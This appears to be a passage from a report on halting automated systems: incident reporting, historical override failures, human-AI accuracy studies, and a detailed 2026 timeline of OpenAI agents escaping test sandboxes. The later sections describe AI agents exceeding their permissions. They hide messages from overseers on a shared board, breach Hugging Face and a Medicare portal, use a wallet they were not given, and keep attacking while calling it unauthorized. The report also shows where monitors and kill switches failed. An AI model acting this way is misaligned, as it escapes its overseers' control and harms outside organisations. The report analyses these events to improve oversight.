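The other objection is that somebody still has to decide what counts as reckless, and that person is usually the boss. GAIN recommends choosing the decision-makers in advance and suggests a panel from safety, operations, management and human resources, which has no obvious place for a colleague of the accused. Denmark's arrangement is better because the investigators who hold the names generally still work as controllers. Making the outcome of ordinary cases predictable to staff matters more than keeping difficult cases rare.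 An operator who can read how the panel judged the last ten cases, with names removed, has a much better idea of what she risks by reporting.

### Blameless reviews in software operations

Companies that run online services often hold a *blameless review*, or blameless postmortem, after an outage. The people involved reconstruct what each of them saw, expected and did, assuming that everyone acted sensibly given what they knew. The written account usually refers to people by role, such as "the on-call engineer", and ends with a list of changes to the system, each with an owner and a deadline.

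A needless stop is easy to leave out of this process because nothing broke. Here is what a review might record if the invoice operator halted the agent over two equal payments that turned out to be for two deliveries:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What did the operator see? | Two payments of $18,400 to one supplier, four minutes apart |
| How likely did a fault seem before anyone knew the answer? | About 20% |
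| How long did it take to halt the agent? | 11 minutes, of which 7 went on looking for the control |
| What did the halt cost? | $50,000 in late-payment charges and overtime |
| What would have settled the question sooner? | Delivery numbers beside each payment |
| What will change? | The finance systems team will add them by the end of the month |

The 20% estimate is the most important entry. It is far above the company's 1% threshold, so the review should conclude that halting was the right decision, even though it turned out to be unnecessary. She should write the estimate down that night, because by morning everyone will feel that the payments were obviously fine. The 7 minutes are also useful to record, since they would have mattered just as much in a real emergency.

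These reviews lack a protection that ASRS has, because the manager who reads one may also decide the operator's pay. In a team of three, replacing the operator's name with her role does not hide her identity.

### What AI companies disclose

OpenAI began publishing cases of agent misbehaviour under a new framework in September 2026. It admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Outsiders had just revealed that its agents were using a German wiki as a message board. The company's leaders had known for weeks, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

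By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most dated from May or June, but that the company did not discover or disclose them until months later. In one case, on 26 June, a model being tested spent cryptocurrency from a wallet that the testers had not given it. OpenAI found out in September.

The framework resembles ASRS in sharing lessons, but OpenAI reports on itself, voluntarily, and chooses what to publish. It gives priority to new mechanisms and to findings that challenge assumptions about safety (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*). Those criteria are sensible for researchers, but a staff member's report of needlessly pausing a training run would probably not meet them. OpenAI also warns that the cases don't reflect how often misalignment occurs (Kobie, 2026,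 *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). When California sued the company in November, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents (IT Pro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). He may have used a wider definition, so the higher count does not prove that OpenAI concealed incidents, but readers of a voluntary list can't tell what is missing from it.

OpenAI has since agreed to give four outside organisations access to its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will see records of flagged behaviour and of interventions, which could show it how often staff stopped a model and how often they didn't.

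Anthropic published its own report on 9 October on unintended actions by its Claude models during evaluations and ordinary internal use. The Eurasia Review opinion article *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* says these actions included submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The company judged the real-world impact minimal and admitted that its alignment training "is not yet sufficient or fully robust on its own".

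After two AI incidents, those affected complained mainly about how long it took to be told. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam but objected that Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026).

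A single figure for the delay doesn't show whether a company was slow to notice or slow to report. Better monitoring is the remedy for slow noticing. In October, OpenAI was still searching about 50 petabytes of records, having already notified more than 100 organisations. A deadline like Denmark's 72 hours addresses slow reporting, provided it runs from when the company should have known, because otherwise a company could meet it by not looking.

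### Legal protection for staff who report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident causing more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The Act protects only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may not cover an engineer on another team who notices something odd. Large developers must also give the protected employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and update them monthly on the investigation.

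That threshold is far above most of the cases OpenAI has published. Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". The European code of practice that OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but according to The Next Web, a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category.

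The EU's whistleblower directive is broader. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, and it protects workers in any role who reasonably believe what they report. Employers must respond within three months, and if they later dismiss the worker, they must prove that the report was not the reason. In the United States, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, proposed nationwide protection for people who report dangers or violations involving AI.

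All these rules protect people who expose a danger or a breach of the law, whereas ASRS protects people who admit their own mistakes. An operator who missed a fault, or halted an agent for no good reason, has usually broken no law and exposed no breach, so she depends on her employer's promise not to punish her. Employees can also resign before speaking out. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned and then criticised the company's level of care in The Atlantic (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His criticism informs the public, but the company loses someone who could have raised the next problem from inside.

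### Sharing incidents between companies

AI developers are roughly where the airlines were in 1974. Google, Meta and Anthropic all traced recent incidents to misconfigured test environments left connected to the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. A warning from one company could have prompted the others to check. OpenAI says there is no industry-wide standard for disclosing such cases, and hopes to develop one with other developers, researchers and regulators.

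Copying ASRS would be harder than it looks. A pilot is hard to identify once her name is removed because there are hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies train the most advanced models, so a description of the incident may be enough to identify the one responsible. Companies also have reason to fear that prosecutors will use what they share, and California's lawsuit probably hasn't reassured them. Denmark's experience in 1997 suggests that companies would then report less.

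Full immunity for companies would be a poor answer, since the Australian government and the Philadelphia police had a right to know what had happened to their systems. In aviation, accidents go to investigators and the public without immunity, while near misses go to a confidential system with no power to punish. AI companies could likewise notify every affected outsider by a fixed deadline, and send accounts of contained incidents, missed alarms and needless stops to an independent body that removes names where it can. NASA already runs a similar system for American railways, so the receiving body would not have to be an AI regulator or start with much knowledge of AI.

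## When a human override makes things worse

An operator can notice something odd, know that she may act, and act without fear, yet still leave things worse than the machine would have. A human override also assumes that the person judges better than the machine in the case at hand. People have overridden machines that were working correctly, with fatal results, and experiments show that ordinary corrections are often wrong too.

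### Three Mile Island and Überlingen

At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators cut back emergency cooling because they thought the reactor held too much water. The pumps had started automatically about two minutes into the accident and were delivering about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) a minute. Two and a half minutes later, the operators switched one pump off and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

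The operators were following their training. The pressuriser, the tank they were watching, normally holds a cushion of steam that absorbs pressure surges, and instructors had warned them never to let it fill completely with water. It was filling, but reactor pressure was falling at the same time, a sign that water was escaping through the stuck valve.

A crew at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with the same make of reactor, had done the same thing in September 1977. That reactor was running at only 9% of full power, and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes, so the core survived. An engineer at the manufacturer then urged his company to tell operators to leave the pumps on, but the advice had not reached Three Mile Island by March 1979. After the accident, the regulator told plants of this type, broadly, to keep the pumps running until measurements showed the water was at least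 50°F (28°C) below its boiling point.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a DHL cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. The two aircraft had been flying at the same height. Both had a collision-avoidance system, which exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

1. Forty-three seconds before the collision, an air traffic controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend.
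2. Seven seconds later, the automatic systems told the Russian crew to climb and the cargo crew to descend.
3. The cargo crew obeyed. A Russian pilot pointed out that the system wanted them to climb, but the aircraft kept descending.
4. With 29 seconds left, the controller, who could not see the systems' instructions, repeated his own.

The controller was covering two workstations alone while a colleague rested, and part of his warning equipment was down for maintenance. His instruction would probably have worked if the cargo plane had stayed level, and the automatic instructions would have worked if both crews had followed them. The aircraft collided because one crew followed the automatic instructions and the other followed the controller. International rules had not made clear which took priority. Since 2003 they have required pilots to follow the automatic system even when a controller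 contradicts it.

Neither override brought the system to a safe stop. At Three Mile Island the operators removed a protection, and two aircraft on a collision course cannot stop, so the Russian crew had to choose between two manoeuvres. An operator who stops a machine can be wrong most of the time and still do good, if needless stops do little harm. But an operator who replaces the machine's decision with her own has to be right more often than the machine, unless one kind of mistake does much more harm than the other.

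### How good people's corrections are

People often reject an algorithm that is more accurate than they are. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In the first, people predicted how well business students had done from their application files. Some watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts, some made their own, and others did both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next ten forecasts or their own. The model was more accurate than people in every experiment, yet those who had seen it perform, and therefore make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than they did. People lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake, which is a reason to take Bainbridge's warning about planted errors seriously.

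Dietvorst's team later found that people are more willing to use an imperfect model if they can adjust its forecasts. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) confirmed this with 280 people forecasting bicycle rentals. Showing people how the model worked did not significantly affect whether they used it. Most departures from the model's forecast increased the error. But 68 people beat the model, and 67 of them had been able to see its forecasts, so some corrections evidently helped.

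*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores typically vary. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision.

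The average hides a large split. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46), and where the AI alone was better, adding a person lost some of its advantage (*g* = −0.54). Two of the tasks used the same interface and an AI with the same accuracy:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
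| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. If so, human corrections are least useful on the tasks where the AI is strongest, and there will be more of these tasks as models improve.

Newer systems have not changed the pattern. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) analysed 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35), although the second figure comes from only 171 results. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 at each stage. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so it probably lags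 behind the models now in use.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analyses more than 41,000 decisions on ten sets of cases, including skin cancers, deepfakes and news headlines. Its figures allow a rough count of good and bad overrides. In every 1,000 decisions, the AI disagreed with the person about 340 times, and it was right in about 210 of those cases and wrong in about 130. People kept their own view in 66% of the cases where the AI was right and 80% of those where it was wrong. That makes about 243 overrides, of which 104, or 43%, were correct. Accepting the AI's answer in all 340 disagreements would have produced 210 correct decisions, compared with the 175 that people achieved.

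Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI decide separately, and that a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, decides when they disagree. This method was more accurate in all ten sets, by 4.45 percentage points overall, but needed the second person in 22 to 49% of cases. The second person also rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who had received the AI's answer as advice.

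Which arrangement is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In those 340 disagreements, people with advice accepted 26 wrong answers from the AI and rejected 139 right ones, while tiebreakers accepted about 69 wrong answers and rejected 61 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as rejecting a right one, giving people advice is better, even though it is less accurate. For an agent that might pay every supplier twice, the ratio is far higher.

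Operators might also learn to make better corrections. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the 2024 data and suggests that people and AI work better together when people find out how their decisions turned out, especially if the AI also explains itself. An invoice operator who halts the agent rarely gets such feedback unless someone checks the payments afterwards and tells her.

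### Child-protection workers and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-protection call workers a tool that scored the risk in each reported case from 1 to 20. The tool labelled a case "mandatory" if it predicted a high enough chance that a child would go into care, and workers then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used the fault to study how workers responded to incorrect scores.

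Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, compared with 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. Social workers who visited the investigated families opened a case for more than half of those with a higher true score and 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had identified families who needed help.

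Despite the nine-point difference, workers still investigated most of the wrongly labelled families. These labels were wrong because the tool had miscalculated its own score, which is easier to detect than a poor prediction made from correct data. The workers could also read the original records, had heard the call, and had done the job for years without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues doubt whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well.

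Randomised trials of similar tools support keeping a person in charge of this kind of decision. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave teams of social workers access to a risk score for a random subset of 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose cases came with a score, although the teams investigated no more families overall. *Better Together?* also estimates that workers with the score did better than the score alone would have done. The trial could not test this directly, because letting the algorithm decide was legally and practically impossible. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score directed more help to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

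These workers had information the algorithm lacked, such as what the caller had just said. The invoice operator also has information the agent lacks if she knows that a supplier made two deliveries, but not if she sees only the ledger the agent has already read.

### Automatic stops

Machines can also stop themselves. An *interlock* prevents a machine from running in a dangerous condition, such as a microwave oven running with its door open. A *reactor trip* shuts down a nuclear reactor when a measurement crosses a limit, and the one at Three Mile Island worked within about eight seconds. Automatic stops are quick and don't depend on an operator who may be tired or afraid of a manager.

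The Therac-25 radiation machine harmed patients after its manufacturer left out the independent hardware interlocks used in its predecessor, the Therac-20, and relied on software instead. Investigators later found one of the same software errors in the Therac-20, where it had blown fuses without harming patients.

Designers can reduce unnecessary stops by using several sensors. Suppose a system has three and stops when at least two detect a fault. If each gives a false alarm 1% of the time, and they err independently, the system stops unnecessarily about 0.03% of the time (3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³). If each misses 5% of real faults, the system misses about 0.7%. But if the sensors share a design flaw, their errors are not independent, and three may be no better than one.

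Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor indicated too steep a climb. Faulty readings triggered it in two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people in total. The day before the first crash, another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft. They overrode the software by cutting power to the motors it was using, which let them land safely.

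A trigger can also change the behaviour it is supposed to control. American stock exchanges have *circuit breakers*, which halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, again if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. They halted trading on four days in March 2020. When China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with limits of 5% and 7%, the rule closed the market twice in four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Traders had probably rushed to sell before a halt locked them in. The authorities then suspended the rule.

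Automatic stops also cover only faults that someone foresaw, so people are left to handle the unusual emergencies, as Bainbridge's irony describes. At Three Mile Island the automatic systems started the right pumps, but no system alerted the operators to the open valve. OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). These procedures would act without waiting for a human decision, but only on problems that OpenAI's monitoring detects.

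### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A common compromise lets either a machine or a person stop the system, but only a person may restart it, and only with evidence that it is safe. The emergency-stop standard for machinery includes a simple version of this rule, in which someone has to reset the stop by hand. The rule doesn't require people to judge better than the machine, because each can make a stop that the other misses. A needless stop does limited harm if the halted state is safe.

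Applying the rule to the wrong component, though, would have been disastrous at Three Mile Island. The pumps protected the reactor, so they needed to be easy to start and hard to stop. A better rule is to make it easy to move towards a safe state and hard to leave one. An organisation therefore has to work out in advance which state is safe for each part of its system.

People are also slower to stop an agent that is hard to restart. If each night without the invoice agent costs $50,000 and it takes three nights to gather the evidence for restarting it, a needless stop costs $150,000, and the company's stop threshold rises from 1% to about 3%, which hardly matters to the company. But if the longer outage triples the operator's trouble from a needless stop from 10 units to 30, while her trouble from a missed stop stays at 15, her threshold rises from 40% to 67%. The company can avoid this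 by letting an on-call colleague restart the agent as soon as someone shows that the alarm was false, and keeping the long review for stops that nobody can explain.

The decision to restart a system is vulnerable to the same pressures as the decision to stop it. A manager whose targets suffer while the system is down should not make that decision, and the company should decide beforehand what evidence a restart requires. Regulators have done little to help. None of the forty AI governance instruments that Perez surveyed fully specifies when a halted system may resume.

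### Shutdowns wider than the fault

A stop can be correct and still harm people who had nothing to do with the fault. In *AI Kill Switches*, written for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out that the same kind of control can be used narrowly or broadly, for example to disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, or to block one internet address or many. Broader action may cause more collateral damage, though they do not estimate how much. They advise looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident, and asking who controls it, how to reach them and how to check that it worked.

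In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models because it was concerned about a way around their safeguards. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who had Mythos 5 for protective work were among those who lost access. If Anthropic had been able to separate its users, the order would have affected far fewer people. According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, public access to Fable 5 returned after 18 days, once Anthropic had built a filter against the method that had prompted the order. Perez treats this staged return as a rare example of a restart that depended on evidence.

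A narrow stop requires knowing where the fault is, which can take time. OpenAI took four days to trace July's attack on Hugging Face to its own agents, but Hugging Face had already stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Stopping harm where it arrives can therefore be quicker and narrower than shutting down every system that might have caused it. Where that isn't possible, the operator's first step should depend on how fast the damage is growing. If it is slow, she can start by halting one supplier's payments and widen the halt if the duplicates continue. If it is fast, she should halt everything and release suppliers one at a time as someone clears them.

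## How OpenAI's staff stopped, and failed to stop, their agents in 2026

People at OpenAI had several chances to stop their agents in the weeks before the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI described most of these chances in a technical report on 26 August, often with times to the minute.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards and relied on isolating the agents from one another and from the internet. A research prototype that the company never meant to release did most of the damage.

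| Date | What staff knew | What they did | What broke down |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | One team saw agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission | No recorded stop | Judging, or passing word on |
| 27 June | On-call staff traced a security alert to agents in a test | Advised that the run need not stop | Judging |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline | Passing word on |
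| 7 July | The known weakness was closed | Resumed testing | Judging |
| 8 to 18 July | From 16 July, that somebody had attacked Hugging Face | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was affected | Noticing |
| 19 July | A new alert pointed to unusual activity on the internal service | Began stopping runs after five and a half hours | Speed |
| 20 to 29 July | Their own agents had attacked Hugging Face | Blocked the test, then shut down the models | Knowing what was still running |

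### The sighting in May and the alert in June

Agents began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service on 12 May, during training runs. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team noticed this and also saw agents reaching the internet when they should not have. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told, or whether anyone considered stopping the training.

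Waiting was harmful because a training run changes the model, and stopping the run does not undo the change. The prototype that later led the attack was trained while agents could access both the messages and the internet. OpenAI found afterwards that serious cases of unauthorised communication became more common during one of that model's training runs, and that training had reinforced the behaviour.

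On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and move around the internal network, but advised that the run did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

OpenAI does not give their reasons. One plausible reason is that ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking can look like a sign the test is working. The on-call staff also knew less than investigators do now. Agents had gained administrator control of the service the evening before, but responders found evidence of this only on 5 July. The word "advised" suggests that someone else, whom OpenAI does not name, made the final decision.

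OpenAI's later 30-minute pause rule would have made the decision easier if it had applied. The on-call staff had established that the alert was genuine, so the rule would have called for a pause even if they thought the activity was harmless. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and OpenAI might not have classed suspicious network activity during a hacking test as one.

### The restart on 7 July

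The agents used the shared service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders discovered that agents had taken it over. The responders took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the weakness, which they reported on 6 July to the company that makes the software. Testing resumed on 7 July. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again by another route.

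According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that point or understand why it mattered. But on-call staff had known about it for eight days, and the team that saw it in May had known for almost six weeks. The people who handled the 5 July incident seem to have treated it as a security fault and repaired it competently, but they did not deal with the agents' tendency to look for ways out and share what they found.

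The restart also makes it harder to say what a stop on 27 June would have achieved. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, goes further than OpenAI, which wrote only that earlier signals could have triggered an earlier response. If staff had halted the run in June, closed the same weakness and restarted two days later, the agents might well have found another. A longer halt, with someone reading the agents' messages before anyone approved a restart, would have had a better chance of preventing the attack.

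### Eleven days without an alert

The agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, just over 76 hours after they got back onto the internet. Once they could run their own commands there, they gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Even a stop that took a full working day would have been quick enough if someone had noticed the breakout by 10 July.

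OpenAI already used monitors to read models' written reasoning on many training runs and on most of its staff's use of coding agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that these monitors did not run on the ExploitGym tests. The agents' reasoning was explicit, and one wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but continued anyway.

Workload may have contributed. According to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that staff sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. They also said that OpenAI ran models under evaluation on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. The same article reports that, the day before the Hugging Face incident became public, OpenAI had already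 stopped a different internal deployment that had escaped its sandbox.

Three outside researchers later spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. Two were from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the number of agents on the message board grew partly because OpenAI launched more sets on 10 and 11 July. By the afternoon of 11 July, most of the agents then using the board had joined the attack. Anyone who had checked the first set before launching the next would have had good reason to hold the next one back. The researchers do not say whether a person approved each launch or it was automatic.

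Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and the investigators could not explain why. Activity on the board fell sharply the next day. We can't attribute this to staff, since OpenAI's account records no decision to stop a run until 19 July.

### From the alert to the last shutdown

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

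OpenAI's security tool raised its next alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Before then, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool, and took control of one of the machines the test environment ran on. The first of these events in OpenAI's timeline came 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, so staff would probably have prevented all of them by halting the runs within half an hour, the time expected under the later rule for the most severe alerts.

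The responders did not yet connect the alert with Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled some because the attacker had used them. Willison (2026), a programmer who reconstructed the events from a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, points out that this exchange was how OpenAI learned it was responsible for the attack.

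That day, staff removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and blocked ExploitGym from running. By 23 July they had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the model behind the attack and other models derived from it. On 29 July staff found one more version of a model from the family and shut that down too. Stopping everything took ten days from the alert, partly because OpenAI did not have a reliable list of everything that was running.

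### Explanations and gaps

OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a blog post published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which admits more because it accepts that staff had enough reason to act. OpenAI also acknowledges in the post that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

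OpenAI can reasonably argue that its decision on 27 June looks wrong only in hindsight, because the activity resembled what the test was meant to produce. That argument is weaker for its inaction in May, when the agents were accessing the internet even though OpenAI had already prohibited it. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, argues that the models probed their surroundings and communicated increasingly often during training, and that this "was not that hidden". OpenAI measured those increases after the incident, when it knew what to look for, but the team had seen some of the behaviour in May.

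No outsider has publicly examined the human decisions. OpenAI limited the METR and Redwood investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the sighting in May and the alert of 19 July. OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope, and almost all the records the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though the investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where noted. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for their experiments. Wijk and colleagues also say that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing.

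The public record leaves out several things that would help explain why the runs continued:

- whether the team that saw the problem in May reported it, and to whom;
- why on-call staff advised against stopping on 27 June, and who accepted the advice;
- who approved the restart on 7 July, and on what evidence;
- whether anyone involved worried about the cost of a stop, or about being blamed for one.

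The last gap matters most for the argument that a human override keeps a system safe. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that its staff were afraid to stop a run, or rules it out. The company plans to clarify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests these powers were unclear in July, though OpenAI does not say so directly.

### The September training run

On 20 September, an OpenAI research model was training on a search task that was supposed to run without internet access. When its searches were unsuccessful, an agent found a way to contact a public chatbot outside the company. It sent a test question about France, then 18 requests for help with its task.

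This time monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. An automatic stop should then have ended the run but did not, and staff stopped it by hand two and a half hours after the alert. This delay, which Stan (2026) put in the headline *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, was less than half as long as the one on 19 July.

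Tom's Hardware writes that the automatic "kill switch" completely failed, whereas NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports only that it didn't go off. OpenAI needs a better switch if the existing one received an order and could not end the run, but a better switch would make no difference if the monitoring had rated the event too low to send an order.

Some evidence supports the second explanation. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report on OpenAI's findings, says that the monitoring did not always give such cases the severity the company expected. In some cases, an agent that had already contacted outside services was judged to have failed to get out because it had not obtained the information it was looking for. A reviewer could easily make this mistake because the outcome looks harmless.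 But it is unclear whether anyone made it on 20 September, or what the reviewer did during those two and a half hours.

After stopping the run, OpenAI also paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, because the incident had exposed a gap in its network controls. The company said its safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further. It reportedly ended on 1 October.

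This was OpenAI's second pause in about two months. After the July incident, it had halted some of its training for two weeks and tightened its security, Fortune reported in August. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, describes the September incident as evidence that those improvements were not enough.

Still, OpenAI did more during the second pause than in early July, when it fixed the one weakness it knew about and resumed testing within two days. In September the company looked for similar routes to the internet, found that other agents had already used some of them, and decided not to return the model involved to training. It gave up a lot over an incident in which an agent had sent 19 messages to a chatbot. After the attack on Hugging Face, managers probably found it much easier to justify a stop that might prove unnecessary.

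### A quicker stop in Britain

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident with an OpenAI model. The institute was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol could attack a simulated network. It had turned off the model's cyber safeguards and given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute considers this omission a possible cause of what followed. OpenAI writes, in its account of tests by outside organisations, that the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

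The institute reportedly ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour on 28 July, which would be several times faster than OpenAI's response nine days earlier. It was probably faster partly because it had defined in advance which systems its agents could touch, so staff did not have to work out whether hacking was part of the test. They also had the example of Hugging Face, which had been public for a week. Their task was probably simpler too, since they had a single test to halt, while OpenAI had to find every copy of a family of models. If the hour was counted from when somebody noticed, it does not include the time the agents had already spent out of bounds.

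### David Robinson's criticism

David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI after the September incident, thinks the company's problem is its culture, and his essay in The Atlantic was titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had spent three and a half years there, helped draft its framework for preparing for severe risks, and overseen the safety reports for 12 major model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*.

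Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes him as saying that this approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He wants AI companies to use the safety expertise of other industries, and he wants new science to show that more capable models will behave safely when unobserved before anyone builds them. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports that he cites both the Hugging Face attack and the failed automatic stop. He also argues that AI companies have far less redundancy than nuclear power or aviation, where engineers try to ensure that no single failure leads to disaster.

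The restart on 7 July fits his description well, since staff fixed the weakness they had found and carried on. According to The Decoder, an anonymous employee told TIME that models had escaped from sandboxes before and that the company always tried to patch the holes, but it was "impossible to patch every single thing" a creative AI could do. People who have seen many escapes end in a repair may no longer see an escape as a reason to stop, much as pilots get used to landing from unstable approaches.

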